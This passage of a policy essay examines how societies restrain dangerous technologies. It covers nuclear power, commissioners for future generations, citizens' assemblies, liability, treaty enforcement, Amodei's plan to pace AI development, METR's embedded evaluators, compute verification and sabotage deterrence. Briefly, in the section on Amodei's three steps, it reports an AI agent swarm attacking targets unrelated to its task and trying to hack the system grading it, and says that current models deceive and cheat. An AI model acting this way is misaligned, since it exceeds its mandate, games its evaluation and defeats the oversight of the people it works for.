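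The tenfold figure probably overstates regulation's role. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in the cost of building American reactors between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. Safety rules can raise these costs, for instance when crews must wait for an inspector, but so can poor management. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

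Defenders of strict rules can also reply that reactors have killed few people partly because the rules were strict. A few decades of operation may be too short to show how often the worst accidents happen. Deaths per unit of electricity also do not include the risk that nuclear fuel plants will help a country build bombs.

These replies are better arguments for careful regulation than for closing working reactors, as Germany decided to do after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. On that evidence, closing the reactors did more harm than the reactors were likely to do.

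Collective action problems and political incentives don't always produce too little regulation. Electricity companies had plenty to gain from nuclear power, but in several countries they lost to its opponents. Those opponents could point to frightening accidents and lived near the proposed plants, so they had strong reasons to organise. An unseen danger in a laboratory far from people's homes has no such opponents. Restrictions on nuclear power also don't necessarily extend to nuclear weapons. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 but is still widely believed to host American nuclear bombs.

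### Choosing the cases

This section covers these five cases because people restrained a technology, or tried to. AI Impacts and Maas also looked for cases of restraint, and selecting cases this way makes restraint look more common than it is. Writers who think restraint is hopeless tend to choose the atomic bomb. Maas points out that failures of restraint are easier to remember, since histories cover weapons that were built and rarely mention those that were not. This bias makes restraint look rarer than it is.

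Studying only the technologies that were restrained also distorts the lessons people draw about what makes restraint work. Suppose the world has had 100 dangerous technologies and restrained 20 of them, 16 of which had good substitutes. If 64 of the 80 unrestrained technologies also had good substitutes, then substitutes made no difference, because 80 percent of each group had them. If only 16 of the 80 did, societies restrained half of the technologies with substitutes and about 6 percent of the rest. The 20 successes look the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether substitutes matter. Leaded petrol had a known substitute from the start and still stayed on sale for half a century, so a substitute does not guarantee prompt restraint.

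Five cases would be too few even if they had been chosen at random. If societies had restrained all five technologies, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 55 percent. A historical sample also could not include a failure that killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

Failure is not inevitable. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can restrain a profitable technology before it does catastrophic damage, and the test ban shows that bitter enemies can keep an arms agreement. The likelihood of failure depends on how often restraint fails in similar circumstances. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list dangerous technologies before finding out what became of them.

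Historians have tried to count every state that considered building nuclear weapons. Maas puts the number of programmes that states undertook or considered at between 31 and 38, and most of them ended without a bomb. Having a substitute for the bomb often helped. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, on which both relied for protection. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, and any one of them could kill millions of people, however many others held back.

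## Domestic institutions for long-term decisions

Companies and governments have usually restrained a dangerous technology only when they had their own reasons to. Many reformers want to change institutions within a country so that officials have such reasons more often. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, trace political short-termism to ignorance about the future, weak motivation to care about it, and the rules that officials work under. They conclude that it needs several remedies. The main proposals tackle different obstacles:

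| Obstacle | Proposed reform | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present has the job of defending future people | Commissioners for future generations; role-play | Gives somebody that job |
| Officials don't know what a decision will do in the long run | Research bodies; impact statements | Makes the effects known and harder to ignore |
| Officials want to win the next election | Citizens' assemblies; a chamber chosen by lot; independent agencies | Gives influence to people who don't stand for election |
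| Companies keep the profit while others bear the harm | Liability; compulsory insurance | Makes companies pay for the risks they create |

A reform can change what officials discuss without changing what they decide, and only the second protects anyone.

### Commissioners for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and gave the post to a judge, Shlomo Shoham. According to a paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, he received every bill, and committees had to invite him to discuss any that he thought important for future generations in a dozen fields, including science and technology. They also had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion, and a summary of it went to the full parliament with the bill.

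Shoham's strongest power turned out to be the right to reasonable time, because a committee in a hurry could not wait for him. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, calls it an informal veto. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham wrote that using it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he used it rarely and only behind the scenes.

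Shoham later told the Knesset House Committee that his office had intervened in 273 matters in five years, including 93 bills (*Protocol No. 127*, 2010). He also claimed that it had started the Knesset's work on raising the retirement age. These figures measure the office's activity, but not how many laws would have been different without it.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him. Krajnyák dates the post's abolition to 2007, but it still existed in law in November 2010, when the committee was debating a bill to abolish it. Members had complained about its cost and its interference in their work. Shoham thought the trouble began when the government changed, after his office had backed long-term policies that hurt people with particular interests. He offered to give up the power to delay bills, but the bill's sponsors objected to having such a commissioner at all.

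Hungary's commissioner, who started work in 2008, was more powerful. He could tell anyone to stop damaging the environment and take them to court if they refused, and he could challenge laws in the Constitutional Court. Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, reports that by the end of 2009 his office had received 422 complaints, completed 97 investigations and found wrongdoing in 26 cases. She worked there, but she lists failures as well as successes. Most of the decisions he changed were local, such as a Budapest district's plan for denser building near a crowded motorway, which the district dropped, though members of parliament also proposed the same changes to a forestry bill that he had. But a court sided with the authorities over a power plant near a world heritage site, and his criticism of the 2010 budget had no effect.

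In 2012, a new constitution merged the commissioner's office with those of the ombudsmen for civil rights and national minorities. The commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, became a deputy and resigned that year. His successors can't take polluters to court, and can reach the Constitutional Court only through their superior. Krajnyák found no official explanation for the merger, though some legal writers feared that separate ombudsmen would contradict each other. The ombudsman for national minorities also lost a separate office, so the government may not have been singling out Fülöp's. Fülöp had also seldom used his strongest powers.

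The weaker office still influences some binding decisions. In 2018, the Constitutional Court rejected a law allowing people to drill wells without limit, and both its judgment and the president's petition cited the deputy's arguments. In *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, Debisso and Szabó (2021) argue that the merged model works well because the deputy and the main commissioner can act together on problems such as access to drinking water. Szabó is not a neutral source, since he was the deputy from 2012 to 2016 and then joined the court.

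Wales chose a softer approach. An Act of 2015 set seven well-being goals and required public bodies to consider the long term. Its commissioner can advise them, review their work and make recommendations, but can't block their decisions. The best-known decision linked to the Act came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner had opposed the road, but the first minister also cited its cost, so it is unclear how much her opposition mattered. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 of the country's local public service boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the commissioner's last major report.

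A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Act in March 2026 and found that progress had been slow and mixed, that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first, and that they could not be held to account under the Act (the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*). According to the Caerphilly Observer, a former minister told the inquiry that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". The committee wants the new Welsh government to reform the Act before the 2030 election.

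The best-known work of these three offices concerned the environment, planning and pensions, so it is weak evidence about catastrophic technologies. A commissioner could do the job well without ever seeing a file about a weapons laboratory. Israel's commissioner could demand documents from public bodies, but a minister could withhold them on national security grounds, and Shoham said foreign and security policy lay outside his remit. Wales does not control its own defence policy.

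### Research bodies and impact statements

John and MacAskill want governments to set up research institutes that study long-term trends and choose their own topics. Legislators might have to read and answer the institutes' reports. A similar body, the US Office of Technology Assessment, produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In one survey, 91 percent of congressional staff called its work useful or very useful. There is less evidence that it changed decisions, though according to one analysis, its studies of synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

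The office also studied catastrophic technologies. In 1993, it estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released over Washington on a calm, clear night, could kill between one and three million people. Reports like this are most useful when officials doubt that a danger is real, and do little to influence officials who accept the danger but fear a rival more.

A posterity impact statement would describe a proposed law's effects on later generations. John and MacAskill model it on the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies have had to write for major projects since 1970. An agency can still go ahead after describing the harm, but opponents can sue if the statement is missing or careless. In 1984, a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to protect them from frost, because the government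 had approved the test without properly assessing its effects. The scientists ran the test in 1987, and the bacteria caused no harm.

Impact statements can therefore delay a risky technology, but they can delay a wind farm or a vaccine factory just as easily. They would also be hard to write for advanced AI. John and MacAskill want them to count future effects without discounting them merely for being far off. A tiny change in the estimated chance of extinction would then outweigh everything else in the statement, and whoever writes the statement could choose an estimate to support either conclusion.

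### Citizens chosen by lot

Another way to escape electoral pressure is to consult people who do not have to win elections. John and MacAskill propose "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and well paid, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations for terms of about two years. Members would not need donors or a party. Studies of similar meetings suggest that people become less polarised when they hear evidence and discuss it.

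The evidence on whether citizens' assemblies influence decisions is mixed. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion and recommended in 2017 that the country allow it. The government called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately and his government weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

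Irish politicians wanted help with a question that had divided them for decades, and they could leave the final choice to voters. A citizens' assembly that recommended delaying superintelligence would instead be asking a government to give up something it wanted, as the French assembly did. Its recommendation might still make a delay easier to defend, because opponents could not easily dismiss a hundred ordinary citizens as corporate lobbyists.

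John and MacAskill's most radical proposal, which they admit is speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be chosen by lot, perhaps with some seats reserved for experts, and no law could pass without the house's consent. Each member's pension would depend on how well things had turned out decades later, perhaps as judged by the house's members at that time.

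No country has tried this, and the pensions would work better against slow decline than against catastrophe. If members ignored a danger with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, they would still have a 99 percent chance of collecting their pensions. If they spent heavily and removed the danger, their successors might see that no disaster had happened, call the spending a waste, and cut the pensions, an example of the preparedness paradox.

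### Speaking as a later generation

Future Design, a body of research in Japan led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, examines whether people decide differently when some of them represent future generations. In an experiment that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three played one after another. Each group could share ¥3,600 or ¥2,700, but if it took the larger sum, both options shrank by ¥900 for the next group. Sixty percent of groups took the smaller sum when one member was told to represent later groups, compared with 28 percent when no one was.

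Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, tried the idea on a real plan in 2015 and 2016. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The first groups mostly tried to fix existing problems, while the others proposed more ambitious, long-term projects. When the groups negotiated, more than half of the measures they chose came from those who had imagined living in 2060. Saijo also reports that Yahaba residents who had wanted cheaper water came to support higher charges to pay for replacing the pipes.

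Taking on the role of someone living in 2060 clearly changed what people said, and in Yahaba it may have changed what the town did. But few people took part, and they could easily guess what the organisers hoped to hear. Water pipes are also an easy test, because the town that pays for new ones gets all the benefit and a rival town can't undercut it by neglecting its own. The role could help officials picture a disaster they have never seen, but imagining life in 2060 assumes that people survive until then.

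### Agencies that elections can't reach

Governments often make promises that they will later be tempted to break. For example, cutting interest rates before an election pleases voters at once, but the inflation comes afterwards. Businesses expect this and raise their prices in advance. Many governments have therefore handed control of interest rates to a central bank whose governors they can't easily dismiss. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder for a person or government to abandon an earlier decision.

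A safety agency could work the same way. Suppose a government promises to block any AI model that fails a safety test, and the leading national company's model fails a month before an election. A minister would be tempted to conclude that the test was flawed, while an official with a fixed term and a secure budget would have less reason to.

There is good evidence that independent central banks make different decisions. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found lower inflation where the central bank was more independent, with no sign of slower growth. Prices rose by about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland but by more than 7 percent in Italy, Spain and New Zealand. The economist Adam Posen objected that countries with strong opponents of inflation, such as banks, tend both to keep inflation low and to make their central banks independent,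 so independence may explain only part of the difference.

A safety agency would lack two advantages that central banks have. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see whether a central bank is doing its job, but nobody can measure how close the world came to a catastrophe. Investors also demand higher interest on a government's debt, sometimes within hours, if it interferes with its central bank, but they have no such reason to react if it dismisses a biosafety inspector. In June 2025, President Trump removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before his term ended, although the law allows this only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

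Independence from elections doesn't protect an agency from capture by industry, and it can make capture harder for voters to correct. Independent regulators may also still be blamed more for the harms they allow than for the benefits they block, which can make them too strict, as with nuclear power.

### Liability and insurance

The law can also act on companies directly by making them liable for harm, which gives them a financial reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance extends this to companies that couldn't pay by themselves. The insurer then has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, as insurers of steam boilers began to do in the nineteenth century. This changes behaviour. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work in the United States would be at least a fifth higher without the insurance that employers must carry.

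But as Wiener's account of weak deterrence implies, neither companies nor insurers can pay for a global catastrophe. An insurer with $50 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so it will charge too little for the larger risk. Nuclear power has the same problem on a smaller scale. American reactor owners must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident.

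As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that companies that cause a smaller accident should also pay for having risked a catastrophe. Suppose releasing an AI system carries a 10 percent chance of an accident costing $50 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The disaster adds $100 million to the expected harm, but no court could collect $10 trillion from the company afterwards. If courts instead added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the 10 percent chance of that accident would raise the company's expected payment by the same $100 million.

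This works only if smaller accidents tend to come first and a court can estimate the odds of the disaster. It would also require a change in the law, because American courts generally award damages beyond the actual harm only for very bad conduct. Legislators have been reluctant to adopt even weaker measures. In 2025, for example, the European Commission gave up on a proposed AI liability directive. Liability also doesn't restrain a government's own weapons programme, which state immunity or secrecy can usually protect from lawsuits.

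### Who would create and keep these bodies?

Short-sighted politicians would have to set up most of these institutions and then leave them alone. Politicians who cared enough about the future to do that would hardly need the institutions, and those who don't have a strong reason to abolish any body that obstructs them. John and MacAskill partly accept this objection. They take Israel and Hungary as signs that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government, and recommend starting with gentler reforms.

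Past cases fit this advice only loosely. The Office of Technology Assessment could only write reports, and a new majority in Congress still closed it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Finland's Committee for the Future, created in 1993, has also had little formal power, but it has lasted, perhaps because its 17 members are members of parliament. A weak body can also survive but have its purpose changed. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

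Gentler reforms also suit slow dangers better than sudden ones. Suppose a strong body would block five bad decisions a year but has a 20 percent chance of abolition each year, so it lasts five years on average and blocks 25 in all. A weak body would block only one every two years but has a 2 percent chance of abolition each year, so it lasts fifty years on average and also blocks 25. Over the first five years, however, the strong body would block about 17 on average and the weak one about 2. For anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, a strong body that the next government abolishes may be worth more than a weak one that lasts.

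Politicians can also create such bodies for short-term reasons, even if they care little about the distant future. Hungary's commissioner owed a lot to good timing. Tóth Ambrusné recounts that a leaked speech by the prime minister had caused a political crisis, and all the parties wanted to show they could still cooperate. A small liberal party that disliked extra bureaucracy agreed once the others abolished a different post to make room. The campaigners announced the deal to the press straight after the parties met, so nobody could back out.

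A crisis can also make stricter regulation politically possible. Congress greatly strengthened American drug regulation in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. This doesn't help if society can't recover from the first disaster, but a smaller accident with the same technology might be enough to prompt regulation. The hacks by AI agents in 2026 led to a voluntary accord within weeks, though not to a law.

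Politicians also find it easier to impose burdens that arrive after they have left office. In 1983, Congress raised the American retirement age from 65 to 67 but phased in the change from 2003 to 2027, when few who had voted for it would still be in office. A government could likewise pass a strict AI law that took effect after the next election. But its successors could repeal the law before it took effect, and a delay of several years might be too long.

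Constitutional protection makes repeal harder. Hungary's 2012 constitution obliges the state to preserve natural resources for future generations, and this gave the Constitutional Court grounds to reject the law on wells. But the same constitution also ended the commissioner's independence, because a party with two-thirds of the seats could rewrite everything at once. Entrenching a rule about AI would also make it harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

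So the objection shows that these reforms are hard to win, not that they are impossible. Time is the bigger problem for AI. Hungarian campaigners published their first draft in 2000 and got their law seven years later, whereas Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the next six to twelve months.

Governments have found it much easier to support future generations in principle. In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, which they will not formally review until 2028. The European Union went a little further and made one of its commissioners responsible for fairness between generations. In November 2025, a panel of 150 citizens chosen by lot gave him 24 recommendations for the EU's first strategy on the subject, which the European Commission scheduled for 2026. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, thinks this work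 can learn from the review of the Welsh Act. Neither the declaration nor the panel gave anyone power to stop a dangerous project.

### The democratic objection

Some people oppose guardians for future generations because they might succeed in influencing policy. Yariv Levin, who sponsored the Israeli bill with Moshe Gafni, told the committee in 2010 that he was happy to receive forecasts from the Knesset's research centre, but objected to an official also saying what the country should do. He argued that voters had elected him to promote certain values, while the commissioner would present his own values as objective. Levin compared debating such an official to arguing with the Oracle of Delphi.

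Supporters answered that the commissioner could only advise. One of them, the environmental campaigner Naor Yerushalmi, said that future generations, unlike every other interest, had no lobbyists. Levin replied that a politician who disagreed with such a prominent adviser would start the public argument at a disadvantage. His objection was reasonable, since a commissioner with no influence over public debate would be of little use.

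Future people also can't dismiss a guardian who misjudges what they want. One commissioner might think future people would want AI delayed until it was safe, and another that they would never forgive a delay in curing cancer. Knesset member Nitzan Horowitz suggested letting each new parliament replace the commissioner, which would make the post more accountable but tie it to the electoral cycle it was meant to be independent of.

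One possible compromise is modelled on central banking. In Britain, elected ministers set the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. A parliament could similarly decide how large a risk of catastrophe it would accept from a new technology, and leave an independent agency to judge whether a particular laboratory or AI model stayed below that level. Voters could then punish the politicians who chose the limit. But legislators would have to state publicly how many deaths they were willing to risk, and the agency could enforce the limit only within the country's borders.

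## Agreements that change rivals' incentives

A government will hesitate to set a strict safety limit if it expects a foreign rival to race ahead. Because no higher authority can make rivals comply, an agreement between them lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member would rather keep it than break it as long as the others keep it.

### How a treaty can enforce itself

Negotiators can build several features into a treaty, each of which answers a different reason for staying out or cheating:

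| Worry | Feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Others will cheat in secret | Inspection | Inspectors living beside missile factories |
| Others won't join | The treaty binds nobody until enough countries have joined | The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that used two-thirds of the chemicals |
| Others will free ride | Trade penalties and payments | Montreal's trade limits and its fund for poorer countries |
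| Whoever goes first will be exposed | Small steps taken in turn | Missiles destroyed in stages |
| Cheats will go unpunished | Retaliation | Each side resumes testing if the other does |

In the two-state race with C at 50, a state gains 5 by racing while its rival pauses, so a promise to pause means little on its own. If inspectors might catch the cheat early enough for the rival to start racing too, which leaves both with −10, cheating makes a state better off on average only when the chance of being caught is below one in three. Inspection can therefore be far from perfect and still deter cheating, provided that somebody acts on what the inspectors find.

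Inspections can let rivals check each other's compliance with an agreement. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. For 13 years, until 2001, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what came out, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

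A membership threshold removes the fear of acting alone. If a treaty among eight states takes effect only once all eight have joined, no state that signs is bound before the others. But the threshold also lets a single country block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, haven't.

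Trade penalties change the payoffs directly. In the same two-state race, a penalty between 5 and 15 on any state that races turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a larger one makes pausing best whatever the rival does. But a trade penalty also hurts the countries that impose it. In AI, those countries could at least withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are sold by a single Dutch company, ASML.

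Carrying out an agreement in small steps helps when neither side trusts the other to do its part. Suppose two governments agree to close ten data centres each. If one closes all ten first, the other can keep its own and gain a large advantage. If they take turns closing one at a time, a government that cheats gets at most one closure ahead and forgoes its rival's remaining closures. The American and Soviet governments never found such a sequence for the Baruch Plan. Small steps take time, though, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a year away.

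If a technology is dangerous enough, a state can't believably threaten to race in response to a rival's cheating. With C at 50 or 150, a state whose rival cheats does better by racing too, so the threat is believable. With C at 300, racing would leave it with −60 instead of −50, so the threat is not believable. This doesn't matter if both states see the danger, since neither then wants to race. But a rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated can cheat without much fear of a response, so a frightened government needs a punishment other than racing, such as cutting off trade.

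### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan with some of these features, under which companies would slow down but not stop training models. Amodei gives two reasons for having changed his mind. The first is that, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing much more of the work of building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that, in the attack by OpenAI's agents, the swarm went after targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it.

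Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His three steps are:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Without them, no company could tell whether its rivals were really pacing.
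2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. A company that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Otherwise slowing down could cost them their lead.

The steps needn't come strictly in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced models and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

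### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has begun the first step. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

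Anthropic soon used that power. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

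Arms inspectors face the same conflict, since a full account of a weapon would help other countries copy it. The usual solution is to let a trusted inspector see the secret and report only whether the owner is complying. That could work between American companies that trust METR, but a Chinese company is less likely to trust an American nonprofit with desks at Anthropic.

METR also has no agreed speed limit to check yet. Without one, a public report that a company is speeding up could give its competitors a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency depends on rivals being willing to slow down in response to each other.

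Other companies have promised less. The voluntary White House accord doesn't commit its signatories to giving outside evaluators permanent access. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

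Karpf is right that voluntary access is weak, and Anthropic's redactions strengthen his case. But Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so they disagree more about whether to trust a company to design the rules than about that goal. A law could fix several of the weaknesses Karpf describes. For instance, it could make companies pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire evaluators, and bar those evaluators from joining the companies for a few years.

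### Competition law

Amodei says some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The main obstacle is competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and other countries have similar laws. An agreement among five companies to improve their products more slowly would look a lot like a cartel.

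Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices led to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress.

Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969, the Justice Department accused America's big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled the case by promising not to do so. Agreements to hold back a dangerous product or a safety device can both look like cooperation between responsible engineers.

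Each company can still slow down alone, and companies can probably share information about hazards. Governments can also remove the problem by ordering the slowdown or setting safety limits in law. An American president can give companies some protection for agreements made under the Defense Production Act, as the government did in 2020 to let them coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also write an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A narrow exemption that covered only published safety limits, with a government official at the meetings, would be harder to abuse than a general one.

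### China's reasons to join

Even a perfect agreement between American companies would leave out Chinese ones. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that pacing would hold back American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, even though Chinese ones already lead. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects instead that Amodei's coalition is too small. It calls for the UN General Assembly to start talks on verifying advanced AI, and for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

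A UN body would have broader support, but it would depend on the same few governments to let it in, just as the Baruch Plan depended on the Soviet Union. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter, and other countries could join later.

Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so his plan offers China no material reward for joining. China would have to accept inspectors and limits and still couldn't buy the best chips. It would gain some safety and a slower American rival. That may be enough if its leaders are frightened, but China joined the Montreal Protocol only once money was on offer.

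The United States could sell China chips in small batches for use in data centres that inspectors can visit, and stop selling them if China refuses a visit. The prospect of losing future chips would give China a reason to comply. But chips already delivered would keep working, so the United States would risk strengthening a rival that later broke the deal. Amodei's position makes sense if he thinks that risk outweighs the benefit of a deal.

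### What inspectors could check

Any of these agreements needs some way to check what the other side is doing with its computers. Recent studies broadly agree that outsiders can monitor the equipment better than the ideas:

| Question | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|
| Does a huge data centre exist? | Usually yes, from satellite pictures and its demand for electricity |
| How many advanced chips does a country have? | A rough figure, because few companies make them, but smuggled chips may be missing |
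| What are the chips at a known site doing? | Possibly a lot with inspectors' access, though much of the technology is unproven |
| Is a small secret site training a model? | Often nothing |
| Has someone found a method that needs fewer chips? | Very little, unless an insider talks |

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a known site. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would have to show inspectors a training history that matched those records, and inspectors would repeat short parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a country secretly used 1,000 of its million chips to break the rules, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The method works only for chips that inspectors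 know about.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules about AI systems that use thousands of advanced chips. They describe six largely independent methods, which rely on security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. If each of three independent methods had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat.

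A cap on the size of training runs would be easier to verify than Amodei's limit on the rate of progress. Satellite images can't show how much of a company's research its AI agents do. Evaluators inside the company might be able to measure this, so his first step matters more to his plan than it would to a simple cap.

### A moratorium

Others want governments to stop the most dangerous work. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. In 2023, over 30,000 people signed the institute's letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no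 major company paused.

Roussel and colleagues find that a prohibition treaty that takes effect only when both countries have joined can suit both if they fear losing control enough. The usual objection to a prohibition is that each country would have a reason to break it. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that binds neither country until both have joined.

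Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Limiting the pace of development requires companies to give up less than a pause does, so they have less to gain by cheating. But a ban is easier to define. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run know that someone has broken the rules, whereas a company accused of going too fast can dispute what counts as too fast.

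A ban would also get harder to enforce over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After four years, training it would take only about 1 percent as much computing, and a violator could do it at a much smaller site. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and monitoring more computers, or restrict research into better methods. Restricting research would keep the cap effective, but it would mean policing what scientists write and think about as well as what they build.

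### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a strategy that needs much less cooperation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying and covertly interfering with training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres and power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

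If each country could reliably wreck the other's project, neither could win the race, so W and L would both fall to zero. With C at 50, racing would then bring an expected loss of 5 and no gain, so both countries would pause without having to trust each other.

The hard part is deciding when to sabotage a rival's project, because sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Suppose a rival's success would do a country 100 units of harm, and sabotage would prevent it but carry a 20 percent chance of starting a war that did 50 units. The expected harm from sabotage is 10 units, so the country should attack if it thinks the project has more than a 10 percent chance of success. An overestimate like the missile gap could therefore start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

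Sabotage can also make a rival more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq then began a much more serious secret weapons programme. A country that expects attacks on its data centres will hide them, bury them or spread them out, which also makes inspection harder.

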